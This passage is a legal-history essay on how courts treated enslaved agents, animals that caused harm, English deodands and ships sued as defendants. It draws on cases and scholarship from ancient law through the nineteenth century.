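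The Supreme Court of North Carolina seems to contradict this in *Batten v. Faulk* (1856). Andrew Shaw, an enslaved man, had signed a promissory note for $75, and Faulk had signed as his surety, promising to pay if Shaw did not. The court wrote that a slave could make no contract because he had "no legal mind." It also released Faulk. A surety for a child or a married woman might still have had to pay, but the judges compared a contract with a slave to a smuggling contract, which was void for everyone involved.

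Ordinary agency law reconciles the two decisions. An agent negotiates the contract, but the principal becomes the party to it, so only the principal needs legal capacity. English and American textbooks already accepted children and married women as agents, although they could not contract freely for themselves. Jack made his contract for the boat's owners, who had capacity. Shaw signed in his own name and had no principal. If he had borrowed the $75 for his owner and on his owner's orders, the owner would probably have owed it.

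In *Governor v. Daily* (1848), the Supreme Court of Alabama suggested that perhaps anyone "capable of comprehending an authority" could be an agent. A constable had seized a flatboat that an enslaved man named Jim managed for his owner. When the constable later had to return it, the man keeping the boat met Jim and said, "Jim, there is your boat." The court held that Jim could take the boat back on his owner's behalf, but that these words counted as returning the boat only if Jim understood that they were meant to. The owner's claim against the constable could therefore depend on what Jim had understood. In *Martin v. Reed* (1861), the same court described a slave's status as an "entire abnegation of civil capacity".

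"No legal mind" was therefore about contracts in the slave's own name. An enslaved person needed an actual mind to act as an agent, so Johnson's dog is a poor comparison. A dog can obey a command, but Jack had general instructions to find freight whenever he could, so he had to judge which cargoes to take. Tippett notes that no precedent made an animal an agent and that married women would have been a closer comparison. She thinks the choice of a dog shows how threatening judges found an enslaved man's authority in business with white people. That is plausible, although Johnson may only have wanted an extreme example.

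### Proving what the owner had authorised

Jack could not tell the court what his owners had said, so Chastain needed other evidence. Two witnesses said the owners had told their captains to take freight whenever they could get it. One owner had also accepted payment for an earlier load.

Chastain also tried to prove a custom on the river. Tippett reads this testimony as a sign of how common the practice was. The Court of Appeals of South Carolina thought the testimony too weak to support the verdict on its own, because all but one of the witnesses described particular instances, and the other may not have understood what a general custom was.

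For four or five years, a Virginia man named Gore sent enslaved workers to a tannery to exchange raw hides for leather. He gave them no written orders. After the tanner died, his estate claimed that Gore owed a balance, and Gore replied that a state law against trading with slaves required written permission. In *Gore v. Buzzard* (1833), Virginia's highest court decided that years of such exchanges were enough to prove that the workers had acted for Gore.

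Some owners notified customers of an agent's authority. In South Carolina, a man named Rogers left an enslaved blacksmith in charge of his workshop and put up a sign telling customers that they agreed to pay according to the smith's records.

Tippett argues that courts recognised enslaved agents because this protected slaveholders' interests. Slaveholders as a group did need strangers to trust the people they sent out. Her explanation fits the slaveholders in these lawsuits less well, because Gore and the boat's owners were both trying to escape a debt when the courts ruled against them.

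### Acts beyond the owner's orders

An enslaved agent could also act without the owner's authority. In *Johnston v. Barrett* (South Carolina, 1831), a man in charge of his brother's slaves told an enslaved woman to choose one of two midwives. On a stormy night, when she was very ill, she chose a third, who had looked after her before. This midwife charged $10, $6 more than usual. The court conceded that a slave could not bind her master without his knowledge or consent, but it made the master pay because the midwife had probably saved the patient's life.

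The owner's duty to provide for the people he enslaved explains this result better than agency does. According to *The Negro Law of South Carolina* (1848), a digest by the state judge O'Neall, if an owner failed to provide necessary food or medical care, anyone who supplied it could make him pay. In an earlier case, a judge had said that the law would "infer a contract against the evidence of the fact" to hold the owner liable. On that view, the owner owed the midwife whether or not the woman had authority to act for him.

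Enslaved agents could also have aims of their own. George, a literate cabinetmaker in South Carolina, handled trade for his owner, Tucker, who was about 80 and had little education. George found a buyer, Belcher, who he expected would take him to a free state, and then arranged for Belcher to buy him and Tucker's other slaves with money George had earned. Some years later, George escaped to Pennsylvania with his wife.

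Tucker's heirs challenged the sale, and in *Belcher v. McKelvey* (1859) the court appears to have cancelled it because George had exercised undue influence over Tucker. The judges did not dispute that George could negotiate for his owner, and their reasoning in effect conceded that he had been the abler businessman.

### Suing for the price

An owner could approve a deal after it was made, which lawyers call ratification. An enslaved man in Kentucky sold a horse to a man named Bryant. The seller's owner, Sheely, had given Bryant written permission to trade with the enslaved man, but the document did not mention a horse. Witnesses understood that the enslaved man was dealing for himself. Sheely sued for the price, and a jury awarded him $27.50.

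In *Bryant v. Sheely* (1837), an enslaved man had sold a horse to Bryant, and Sheely, who owned the man, sued Bryant for the price. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that Sheely should win simply because he owned the seller. The horse had been Sheely's, like everything else the seller acquired, and Sheely could have reclaimed it if he had never consented to the sale. But by suing for the price, he accepted the sale and the seller's authority to make it. That authority included setting the price and receiving the money, so Bryant owed nothing if he had already paid the seller.

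If the horse was worth $40 and the agreed price was $30, an owner who rejected the sale could recover an animal worth $40. An owner who sued on the contract could recover only $30. If the buyer had already paid, the owner could recover nothing from the buyer, but he could take the $30 from the enslaved man if the man still had it.

This stopped owners from enforcing a sale while denying the seller's authority, but it required a legal fiction. Although the seller had apparently been trading for himself, the court treated him as Sheely's agent because he had no other legal way to sell a horse.

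South Carolina's judges refused to let an owner sue on a note that a debtor had made out by name to the owner's slave, because a slave could not make a contract. Judge Cheves dissented. O'Neall agreed with him and presumed his reason was that a master could adopt such a contract as his own.

### Permission to trade

Slave states also punished people who traded with slaves without the owner's permission, and often required that permission in writing. Kentucky's act of 1829 heavily penalized anyone who bought from a slave without a document naming the article. In Charleston, according to O'Neall, enslaved residents with a written ticket could sell fruit, fish and garden produce, or shop for their owners. For most other trade, a magistrate could confiscate the goods and order up to twenty lashes.

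Legislators wanted to keep enslaved people from buying drink, selling stolen crops and doing business for themselves. But strictly requiring written permission would also have made it hard for owners to send them on errands. In *Jones v. Allen* (1858), the Tennessee Supreme Court observed that by "universal usage" enslaved people went about their owners' business without written authority. Tennessee's 1829 act on liquor had required a written permit from the owner, but from 1842 any form of permission was enough.

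A prosecution could fail because an enslaved person had acted as someone else's agent. An Alabama overseer told a man named Powell that he would send an enslaved man, John, for some liquor. John came with a jug, and Powell filled it. The arrangement seems to have been a trap, and the state prosecuted Powell for selling to a slave without a written order. In *Powell v. State* (1855), the Supreme Court of Alabama decided that Powell had sold the liquor to the overseer and that John was "merely the instrument".

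A buyer's guilt could depend on whom the enslaved person was trading for. In *State v. Honeycutt* (1864), an enslaved man carried a bag of corn to Honeycutt's house at night and threw two stones on the roof. Honeycutt came out and took the corn. The man's owner had followed him and was watching. Honeycutt argued that the owner's presence made the sale the owner's act. The Supreme Court of North Carolina agreed that a slave could deliver corn as his master's agent without a written licence. But the man had signalled in secret and did not know his owner was there, so the court presumed he was trading for himself and upheld Honeycutt's conviction.

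In *State v. Anone* (South Carolina, 1819), an overseer named Fulton suspected a shopkeeper, Anone, of trading with slaves, so he sent an enslaved man to the shop with corn and watched. Polydore, Anone's enslaved clerk, took the corn in exchange for some goods. The court held Anone guilty by treating Polydore as his agent. Anone had left Polydore in charge and told him to buy even 10,000 bushels if sellers brought them.

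The court would not treat the enslaved man Fulton had sent with the corn as Fulton's agent. If it had, Anone would have been trading with Fulton, which was legal. Tippett regards this as a departure from ordinary agency law. The judges gave their reason fairly openly, saying that such traps were an effective way to catch people who traded with slaves.

### Hiring their own time

Under an arrangement called self-hire, an enslaved person found work, paid the owner a regular fee and kept the rest. Owners liked it because they could charge more than an outside employer would pay. In a 1792 South Carolina case, a woman who hired her own time had used her savings to buy and free another woman, Sally. The buyer's owner claimed that Sally belonged to him because the money had legally been his. The jury found for Sally without leaving the jury box.

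Southern states later banned self-hire, though it remained common in towns. A South Carolina act of 1822 barred owners from letting male slaves hire out their own time, and O'Neall notes that owners who did so forfeited the slaves. Alabama fined the owner $50.

Spencer, an enslaved house painter in Alabama, paid a fee to the man who had hired him from his owner and then found his own customers. He also arranged to hire another enslaved man, George, for a year. A white man named Stanley signed a bond to pay George's owner $140. In *Stanley v. Nelson* (1856), the Supreme Court of Alabama confirmed that a slave could be an agent for his owner or hirer. If Spencer had made the deal as an agent, the bond could be valid. If he had been trading for himself "as a freeman", it was void. A jury had to decide in which role he had acted, although he would have said much the same to George's owner in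 either case.

Daniel Jones, who made and sold buggies in North Carolina, had an agent of his own named Barker. Barker sold a buggy and a donkey for him and held $225 of the proceeds. The man who had sold Jones the donkey claimed the money, and so did the estate of one of Jones's owners. Barker asked the court whom to pay.

In *Barker v. Swain* (1858), Ruffin decided that neither the donkey's seller nor Jones's owner had a right to the money. The seller had traded illegally with a slave. Ordinary property rules would have given the owner his slave's earnings, but the court declined to help him collect them because he had illegally let Jones live as a free man. Jones could not sue either, because he had no legal capacity, so Barker could keep the money. An enslaved person could be someone's agent but not a principal, because an agent's acts depend on the principal's legal capacity.

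Tippett concludes that courts tolerated enslaved agents but saw self-hire as a threat to slavery itself. She also questions the sociologist Orlando Patterson's view that an enslaved person who used the master's power was still powerless. In her view, people such as Simon Gray gained some real control over their time, their dealings and other workers. But they could easily lose it. Jones was working to buy his freedom for $300, and Barker's $225 would have covered three-quarters of that price.

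### No fund for creditors

Unlike Roman suppliers, most Southern creditors could not claim against a slave's fund, or peculium. Louisiana was an exception for a time under its Code Noir of 1724, translated in BlackPast's *Black Code of Louisiana*.

Louisiana's civil code of 1825, reprinted in the state's *Appendices* (1940), still mentioned the peculium, but its articles on masters' liability gave creditors no claim on it. Those articles kept only the older rules that made masters liable for deals they had ordered, entrusted to the slave or gained from.

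The difference would have mattered to someone who sold $60 of leather on credit to an enslaved shoemaker with $100 in his fund. If the shoemaker owed his master nothing and the master had gained nothing from the leather, the seller could collect the whole $60 under the code of 1724 and nothing under the code of 1825. In North Carolina, the seller would also have recovered nothing if the shoemaker was trading for himself, and could have been prosecuted for the sale.

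Owners could still let enslaved people keep savings. In *White v. Cline* (1859), North Carolina's Supreme Court allowed a fund of $410 in an enslaved man's name, as long as his master kept "the actual, as well as legal control". The man had no right to the money if his master changed his mind.

Agreements to buy freedom were just as insecure. In *Jackson v. Bob* (1857), the Arkansas Supreme Court considered a will that allowed Bob to "work out his value". The court refused to enforce the promise, whether or not he had done the work. It reasoned that his labour and any earnings already belonged to his master, so he had nothing to give in exchange. But Louisiana's 1825 code let slaves make contracts for their own emancipation and go to court to claim their freedom.

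## Animals that were sued, surrendered or executed

The South Carolina judge who held Jack's owners to the contract Jack made added that a master would also answer for a dog acting on his command. Almost four thousand years ago, lawmakers were already deciding who should pay when a dog or an ox hurt someone.

### The ox that gores

Under the laws of King Hammurabi of Babylon, from about 1750 BCE, a man whose bull gored a passer-by to death in the street owed nothing unless people had told him that it habitually gored and he had neither covered its horns nor tied it up. In that case, according to Torah in Motion's translation, he owed half a mina of silver (30 shekels) for a free man and a third of a mina for a slave. Eshnunna, a city that Hammurabi later conquered, had a similar law with different sums. Exodus 21 also treats warned owners differently, but it requires the ox to be stoned in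 every case. The sums below come from St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox*.

| Case | Eshnunna | Hammurabi | Exodus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner had no warning | No penalty | No penalty | Stoning of the ox; the owner goes free |
| Owner had a warning, free victim | 40 shekels | 30 shekels | Stoning of the ox; the owner dies or pays a ransom |
| Owner had a warning, enslaved victim | 15 shekels | 20 shekels | Stoning of the ox; 30 shekels |

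In the English text of Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation*, the verse about slaves does not repeat the condition about a warning. When the victim was free, an owner who ignored a warning could lose his life. Jackson (1974) argues in *The Goring Ox Again* that the victim's family decided whether to accept a ransom, so no owner could count on one. He also thinks that a warned owner had to kill the ox, not just guard it. The Hebrew words for "guarded" and "destroyed" differ here by one letter, and the ancient Greek translation has "destroyed".

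The same rule applied when the ox killed a child, so a careless owner had to answer for the death himself. Under Hammurabi's law on builders, by contrast, a builder's son was put to death if a badly built house collapsed and killed the customer's son. *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* treats the verse about children as a sign that Exodus was replacing this kind of vicarious punishment.

Jacob Finkelstein, a historian of Mesopotamia, argued that the ox was stoned because God had made human beings masters of the animals. An ox that killed a person therefore committed, in words that Jackson quotes, "a variety of 'high treason' against the divinely ordained hierarchy of creation". This explains why the ox died even if its victim was a slave. The 30 shekels compensated the slave's master for lost property, but the stoning treated the death as that of a human being. An ox that killed another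 ox was not put to death. If neither owner had reason to expect the attack, they sold the surviving ox and divided the price and the carcass. In a rabbinic example from Torah in Motion, each ox was worth 200 dinars and the carcass 50, so each owner ended up with 125.

Jackson doubts that anyone originally saw the ox as a criminal. In early Israel a murdered man's kinsman hunted down the killer, usually with a sword. Crowds stoned what they feared, and stoning meant that nobody had to go near the ox. Exodus does not mention a trial, and Jackson suggests that semi-nomadic herders may have been content to drive the ox into the desert.

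Exodus forbids eating an ox stoned for killing a person. This is hard to explain if the aim was safety, because the owner could have removed the danger by butchering the ox and keeping the beef. Jackson replies that stoning spoiled the meat, much as an attack by wild animals would have, and that an owner who slaughtered the ox before the crowd arrived could probably keep the meat. This seems plausible for the early period, but later rabbis did think in terms of guilt. They required a court of 23 judges, as in other capital cases, and acquitted an ox that had crushed a man while scratching itself against a wall.

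### Damage without wrong in Rome

Roman owners had the same choice for animals as for slaves. Under the Twelve Tables, they could pay for the damage or hand over the animal that had done it. But the jurists did not believe an animal could do wrong. Ulpian explains that the praetor's term for such harm, *pauperies*, meant damage without wrong, because an animal is "deficient in reason" (Scott's translation).

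The jurists therefore needed another reason to make someone pay. The Lex Aquilia, the general statute on unlawful damage, required fault, and Ulpian classed damage by an animal with damage by an insane person or a falling roof tile, as damage without fault. Owners were liable for their animals because they owned them. If an owner died, his heir was liable as the new owner, not because he had inherited a debt. As with slaves, the claim ended if the animal died before the trial formally began.

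An owner who could have prevented a slave from doing harm lost the right to surrender the slave, but the *Digest* title on animals has no such rule. A careless handler faced a separate claim for his own fault, for example if a vicious dog broke away from him and a stronger person could have held it.

Much of the title is about what caused the animal to do harm. The owner was liable if his horse kicked someone who was patting it, but if the horse kicked because somebody had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person instead. If a mule's load fell on someone because the driver had overloaded the mule, the driver was negligent. Where one animal provoked another, the victim sued the owner of the one that had started it. Alfenus was asked about a mule at an inn that lashed out after a horse sniffed at it, breaking the leg of the groom who was leading the horse. He let the groom sue the mule's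 owner, so he apparently did not think that sniffing counted as provocation.

Quintus Mucius applied the same idea to two rams or two bulls that fought until one killed the other. If the dead animal had attacked first, its owner could claim nothing. If the survivor had attacked first, its owner had to pay or surrender it. Chief Justice Merrick of Louisiana wanted much the same rule after the fight between Joe and Jack, but for the opposite reason. He argued that both men had reason and a will, which Roman jurists said rams lacked.

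Although neither ram could do wrong, the jurists asked which had "provoked" the other because they were looking for the cause of the damage. They asked the same kind of question about the overloaded mule and the injured horse. The answer could be a person, another animal or the animal's own temper.

Under Roman property law, a wild animal belonged to its keeper only while he had it under control, so if a bear escaped and mauled someone, Ulpian held that its former owner owed nothing. This left people least protected against the most dangerous animals. Another Roman rule, quoted in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966), gave them some protection. Anyone who kept a dog or a dangerous beast where people commonly passed owed 200 solidi if it killed a free person, and whatever the judge thought fair if it injured one.

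### Pigs on the gallows

In medieval and early modern Europe, courts also executed animals. Evans (1906) collected hundreds of cases in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* and, following the legal historian Karl von Amira, distinguished two kinds of proceeding. Secular courts tried individual domestic animals, mostly pigs, for killing people. Church courts took action against rats, locusts and other pests to drive them off the crops.

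In December 1457, officers at Savigny in Burgundy arrested a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. They also jailed the owner, Jehan Bailly. According to the article *Pigs Might Try*, two lawyers appeared for the prosecution and perhaps one for the pigs, and the judge heard at least nine witnesses. He found that Bailly should have watched his animals much more carefully, but held the pigs responsible for the death.

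The judge sentenced the sow to hang by her hind feet from a tree. The piglets had blood on them, but nobody could prove they had joined in, so the court offered to return them to Bailly if he guaranteed to produce them should more evidence turn up. He refused to answer for them. About three weeks later, as Evans recounts, the court declared them ownerless and gave them to the lady of Savigny.

In 1386, a court at Falaise in Normandy condemned a sow that had killed a child by tearing its face and arms. Evans writes that the hangman maimed the sow's head and forelegs in return, then hanged her, dressed in a man's clothes, in the public square. He cites a receipt showing that the hangman received ten sous and ten deniers for the execution and ten sous for a new glove. The clothes are harder to verify, because a local church's painting of the execution was whitewashed in about 1820 and no copy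 seems to exist.

Receipts like this one are the best evidence that the executions took place. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, found a series of them in the accounts of the dukes of Burgundy, listed among ordinary expenses with no sign that the clerks thought them unusual. Many describe the animal's act as murder, the term for a deliberate or hidden killing that no court could pardon. In 1349, a prison in Normandy held a pig for 146 days and charged two deniers a day for it, the same as for a human prisoner. Because the receipts are records of expenses, they contain little about why anyone thought an execution necessary.

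MacGregor calls Evans "at times a dubious source", and the evidence for some of Evans's cases is weaker than it looks. Several historians have repeated his claim that monks convicted a pig at Fontenay, near Paris, in 1266. Frank, in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, checked the chronicle that Evans had used at second hand. It records that a steward burned the pig *en la Cour*, which Frank translates as "in the courtyard". He thinks the steward was probably destroying a dangerous animal whose flesh people considered unclean.

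Some courts took an animal's will into account. In 1750 a French court condemned a man to death for bestiality but acquitted the donkey, because she had not participated willingly. The local prior and leading residents had signed a certificate of her good character.

### The rats of Autun

The evidence for the best-known church case is among the poorest. Bartholomew Chassenée, a French lawyer, is said to have defended the rats of Autun against a charge of eating the province's barley. Krems, in *Rats, Pigs, and Statues on Trial*, dates the case to 1522. Chassenée first objected that a single summons could not reach rats living in so many villages, so the court had priests read out a second one in every parish. When the rats still failed to appear, he argued that nobody had to obey a summons to a place he could not reach safely, and that the rats faced a long journey with cats lying in wait.

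The story comes from the historian Jacques-Auguste de Thou, who was born after Chassenée's death, and it does not include a verdict. Chassenée's own 1531 treatise on excommunicating insects is much better evidence of how such proceedings worked. The people of Beaune had asked the church court at Autun to curse insects that were damaging their crops, and the court had done so. Chassenée considered whether this was lawful, given that animals have no reason and so cannot commit crimes. He answered that a court could act to prevent future harm even where it could not punish past harm.

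Nobody owned the rats or the insects, so these cases did not involve the dual status of property and agent. The court could not take them from an owner or order anyone to pay. It also could not arrest them, except for a few specimens that officials sometimes killed while the priest pronounced the curse. The pigs were valuable property, and hanging one cost its owner money.

### What happened to the owners

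The owner usually lost the animal and suffered no other punishment. Courts fined owners only when they had done something wrong themselves. In 1499 a court near Chartres hanged a pig for killing an infant and fined its owners eighteen francs for negligence, because the child had been in their care. In 1317 a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, and its owner hid it from the judges. He had to pay a fine and the value of the horse, and the judges then hanged an effigy of the horse.

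Some owners fought to keep their animals. In 1379 three sows killed a swineherd's son near Saint-Marcel-lès-Jussey, and a court condemned the sows and the two herds that had run towards the scene. The prior who owned one of the herds petitioned the Duke of Burgundy, who pardoned every pig except the three sows. Evans also describes a German rule that required the offender in a bestiality case to compensate the owner of the executed animal. If the offender had no money, the public treasury paid. Virginia likewise compensated the owners of condemned slaves.

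### Why courts executed animals

Evans believed that people executed animals because they feared that an unpunished killing would let demons take possession of the place and the people living there. To support this, he cites an exorcism manual published in Stuttgart in 1893, five centuries after the sow of Falaise was executed. Fear of demons might explain the effigy at Bondy, since something had to atone for the death, but it does not explain why the owner usually went free.

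Finkelstein's explanation does better on this point. If the offence was an animal's revolt against its human masters, the owner had no part in it. *All the Lizards Stand and Say "Yes, Yes, Yes"* (Pervukhin, 2003) notes that European lawyers regularly justified the trials by citing the ox in Exodus, the passage Finkelstein interprets. But Exodus also condemned to death an owner who had ignored a warning, while the courts in these cases imposed nothing harsher than fines on owners.

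The law professor Paul Schiff Berman argues that the trials helped a community make sense of a death by turning it into a story with a crime, a culprit and a sentence, and that they were not mere superstition. The care people took over procedure is consistent with this. In 1576, after a sow mauled a child in Schweinfurt, the town's hangman hanged it without waiting for a judgment and had to flee for usurping the court's powers. At Bondy the owner had already paid the fine and the horse's value, so neither money nor deterrence explains the effigy.

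Berman's theory is hard to disprove, because almost any public ceremony can be described as telling a story. It also doesn't explain why the court at Savigny treated the sow as the culprit rather than Bailly, whom the judge had found careless. Finkelstein's theory does explain this, so the two may work best together. Pervukhin adds that the proceedings had an element of play, which seems more convincing for Chassenée's argument about cats than for a trial over the death of a five-year-old.

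The executions may instead have been aimed at owners. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, thought the law in Exodus deprived an owner of his goring ox to make him more careful. In 1567 a court at Senlis hanged a sow and threatened to fine anyone who let such animals run loose. But a fine alone would have taught an owner the same lesson more cheaply. The execution of a sow at Mantes in 1403 cost almost 70 sols, including 54 for a hangman from Paris, and the authorities generally paid such costs.

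### What the owner knew

England had few if any trials of this kind. Until 1846 the Crown could claim an animal that had killed someone as a deodand, but a person bitten by a dog had to sue its owner. The owner of a dog, horse or ox was liable only if he knew that his particular animal was inclined to do that kind of harm, a rule that Tennessee and Missouri judges considered in cases about enslaved people.

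Lawyers nicknamed this the "one free bite" rule, which is slightly misleading because an owner could know his dog was dangerous from its regular lunging at strangers, even if it had never bitten anyone. Once he knew of the danger, he was strictly liable, even if he had chained the dog with care. English courts also treated the knowledge of a servant in charge of the dog as the owner's own. For bears, lions and other dangerous species, the victim did not have to prove knowledge, because courts assumed that anyone who kept such an animal knew the danger.

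Suppose a dog worth 10 coins bites a free man for no apparent reason, and his medical costs and lost wages come to 60. A Roman owner could hand over the dog and lose only 10, whether or not it had bitten anyone before. A common-law owner owed nothing if he had no reason to think the dog was dangerous. If he knew it was, he owed all 60 and could not surrender the dog instead, so the victim often needed to find a neighbour who had complained about the dog before. Many American states have since passed statutes that make owners pay for a first bite.

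## Objects and ships forfeited for what they did

If a cart, ladder, ship or animal killed someone, the English Crown could claim it as a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". In theory, the king's almoner sold the forfeited thing and gave the money to the poor, as Hockstad explains in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*.

In about 1313 a merchant from Caen, Nicholas du Vual, lost £50 in this way. According to Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, his servant was carrying the money home, sewn into a shirt, when he missed his footing at night and drowned in a river. The Bishop of Ely, who had the right to deodands there, kept the coins until the king told him to return them. Butler thinks the bishop's officials blamed the money only to take it. But £50 in silver pennies was 12,000 coins weighing about 17 kilograms, so the weight may have helped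 drown the servant.

### From the inquest to the payment

After a sudden death, the coroner held an inquest with a jury of local men. The jury decided how the person had died and whether any animal or object had "moved to" the death. If one had, they valued it, and the sheriff or another local official had to account for that sum. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* finds that practice varied after that. Some owners paid the value and kept the thing, while others had to give it up.

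The Crown granted many lords, churchmen and towns the right to collect deodands in their own areas. It also gave away individual deodands. In 1281, for example, the king gave the Dominican friars of London a cart, four horses and a load of wool and cheese, worth 50 shillings (£2.50) in all.

An owner could lose property without having done anything wrong. Lord Campbell, a former Attorney General, explained the rules to the House of Lords in 1845, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If somebody took his sword without permission and killed a man with it, the Crown could claim the sword. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary waggon, the Crown could claim only the wheel. If the waggon was moving, the Crown could claim the waggon, the horses and the load. It could not claim a house door that fell on someone, because the door was part of the building.

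### What juries chose to blame

Anna Pervukhin, whose study of deodands Kirton-Darling relies on, argues that juries made most of this law. Legal writers then tried to find rules in the juries' decisions.

Jurors often blamed a death on something cheap. After a mill killed William Wanter in 1377, they named only the moving part, worth 3 shillings, so the miller kept his mill. When a cart ran over a child, jurors might decide that only its wheels had been moving. In 1386 a ten-year-old German boy had a seizure on a ship at Boston in Lincolnshire, fell onto some rocks and later died. The jury blamed the rocks, which it valued at 4 pence, rather than the ship.

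Juries also ignored the rule about movement when they wanted to. When William Bonefaunt, who was drunk, fell from the top of a staircase in London, the jury valued the stair at 6 pence, although it had not moved and was presumably part of the building.

Juries seem to have overvalued some objects. In 1336 a drunken seaman slipped while climbing down a rope and fell to his death. The jury valued the rope at 10 shillings, which Butler says would have bought a decent cow. She wonders whether the jurors wanted to punish the shipmaster for not supervising his crew.

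Owners had reason to fear an inquest because they could not rely on a lenient jury. In 1285 the Earl of Lincoln fled with a horse worth 40 marks, about £27, after a jury declared it a deodand. He later had to pay its value and a fine. In 1381 the House of Commons complained that the loss of ships discouraged people from building new ones and would "destroy the fleet forever". In 1377 the king had already refused to abolish the custom, but he offered to consider waiving it for owners who asked. Butler thinks this arrangement suited the king because he kept the income and could look merciful.

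Teresa Sutton, a historian whose work Kirton-Darling draws on, found large deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire. Historians used to think the practice had almost died out by then, but it may only have escaped official attention.

### Juries against the railways

In 1833 a train of three sand wagons killed a girl named Jane Hazell, and the jury set a deodand of £2 on one wagon and its sand. In 1840 a jury set a deodand of £2,000 on two railway engines. The Spectator reported that the coroner had blamed the railway accident on the recklessness of a man named Simpson, who also died.

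Jurors sometimes used the amount of a deodand to express an opinion. When a man died after Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage ran into a silversmith's shop, the jurors set the deodand at £10 to show that they "disapproved, as dangerous" of such vehicles on ordinary roads, according to The Spectator.

The best-known railway case came after these. Early on Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip in a cutting at Sonning, near Reading. The heavy goods wagons at the back crushed the third-class carriages against the front of the train, and nine people died. The jury set a deodand of £1,000 and blamed the company for putting passengers so close to the engine and for failing to keep a proper watch on the cutting. The company's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, argued that the front was the safest place because another train might run into the back. One of the nine died in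 hospital, and a second jury added £100.

*The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. Robert Palmer, the local lord of the manor, wrote to the paper that he might not be entitled to the money. The courts overturned both deodands, and the company never paid them. Sutton found in the company's accounts that it did pay hospital bills for the injured. Two months after the accident, the Attorney General told the Commons that he knew of no plan to change the law, according to Hansard.

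The Court of Queen's Bench, which reviewed inquests, almost always quashed deodands that juries had imposed as a punishment. Campbell thought this was right, because a deodand was not a penalty for an owner's offence. If a jury found gross negligence, he argued, it should have returned a verdict of manslaughter against whoever was responsible, and deodands did not apply to manslaughter. A company could therefore avoid paying because of the same negligence the jury wanted to punish.

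Thomas Wakley, a coroner and Member of Parliament, tried to draft a deodand that would survive in court. After an accident on the London and Birmingham Railway, possibly the one in 1840, a jury set the deodand at £2,000 because the company had kept on a man with a record of serious misconduct. Wakley's solicitors drew up the finding, the Attorney General revised it, and a leading barrister checked it and said it "would hold water". According to Hansard, Wakley told the Commons that the court had treated it as almost worse than waste paper.

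The historian Harry Smith suggests that juries had little choice about these large sums, because the whole train had moved and was obviously valuable. Kirton-Darling disagrees, since jurors could have named one part or chosen a low figure, as Jane Hazell's jury had done. Some juries also used deodands to bargain. In 1833 a jury's threat to impose one apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a dead man's widow.

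### Why Parliament ended deodands

A man could sue a coach company that carelessly broke his leg, but if the company killed him, his family could claim nothing. The usual justification was that no sum could equal the value of a life. According to Hansard, Lord Brougham pointed out that the law therefore treated a life as worth nothing.

Deodands did little to fill this gap, because the money went to the Crown or a local lord. Either could pass it on to the dead person's family, and in 1825 the widows of two London men received deodands of £50 and £10. In 1837 a fund for the widow of the stuntman Robert Cocking obtained the parachute that had failed, though she never collected it.

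The amount depended on the value of the object, as a minister pointed out in the Commons debate in Hansard, and not on what the family had lost. A man's children needed the same support whether a £5 cart or a £1,000 engine had killed him.

Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, called the law of deodands barbarous and absurd. But he thought it was the only existing safeguard against deaths from reckless conduct, and Hansard reports that he saw this as a strong reason to give families a claim of their own. Campbell agreed, and had said in 1845 that he would not abolish deodands unless families gained a right to sue.

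The courts were already quashing most of the large deodands, so railway companies had less to gain from the abolition of deodands than Butler implies in calling them largely responsible for it. They may well have lobbied for abolition in private, but Campbell expected railway interests in the Commons to resist his two bills, and said that one company alone could muster eighty votes.

Stuart Wortley, a Member of Parliament, objected that the poor would lose a cheap and quick form of compensation. The Commons rejected his proposal for further inquiry by 51 votes to 6. The Act, reprinted in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, described the old law as "unreasonable and inconvenient" and abolished it from 1 September 1846. The families' new right to sue had taken effect six days earlier.

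Campbell hoped that damages would teach careless companies "a proper lesson", according to Hansard. But judges warned juries not to use damages to punish railway companies, as Kirton-Darling explains. Wortley's worry about the poor was justified, because families had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive lawsuit, and the courts held that workers had accepted the risks of their jobs.

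### Ships as defendants

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Early Forms of Liability* (1881) that the thinking behind deodands had survived in the law of ships. He thought many legal rules outlive their reasons. A custom produces a rule, people forget the custom, and lawyers then invent a sensible reason for keeping the rule.

In Holmes's account, the liability of things began with revenge. Under King Alfred's laws, for example, a tree that killed a man went to his family. Holmes thought ships were easy to treat this way because a ship seems more alive than any other object, and people call it "she".

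The Supreme Court's language supported him. In *The Palmyra* (1827), the United States Navy had captured a Spanish privateer on suspicion of piracy, and the owners argued that the government needed a criminal conviction before it could take their ship. Justice Joseph Story replied that "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". The owners got their ship back anyway, because the judges could not agree on whether there had been piracy.

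The captain of the *Malek Adhel* attacked several ships on a voyage from New York in 1840, without the owners' knowledge or approval. In 1844 the Supreme Court condemned the ship under a piracy statute but returned the cargo. Justice Story quoted Chief Justice Marshall's earlier statement that a ship "acts and speaks by the master", meaning its captain. Story also argued that taking the ship was the only adequate way to stop such attacks or compensate the victims. Hockstad cites the case as evidence that deodands entered American law. The case seems weak evidence for this, since the Court was applying a piracy statute and not punishing a ship for causing a death.

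In *The China* (1868), a steamship leaving New York hit and sank another vessel through the fault of a pilot whom state law had required the ship to take. The Supreme Court still held the ship liable. Justice Swayne pointed out that a claim against the pilot alone would often be worthless, because a pilot could seldom pay for so much damage. But in 1901 the Court decided that a shipowner was not personally liable for a compulsory pilot's negligence. A victim of such a collision could therefore recover by suing the ship but not by suing its owner.

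### Guilt or security

Holmes knew of a more practical explanation for suing ships. It was easier to seize a foreign owner's ship in port than to pursue him through the courts of another country. Holmes accepted that this had helped the practice survive, but did not think it explained how the practice began.

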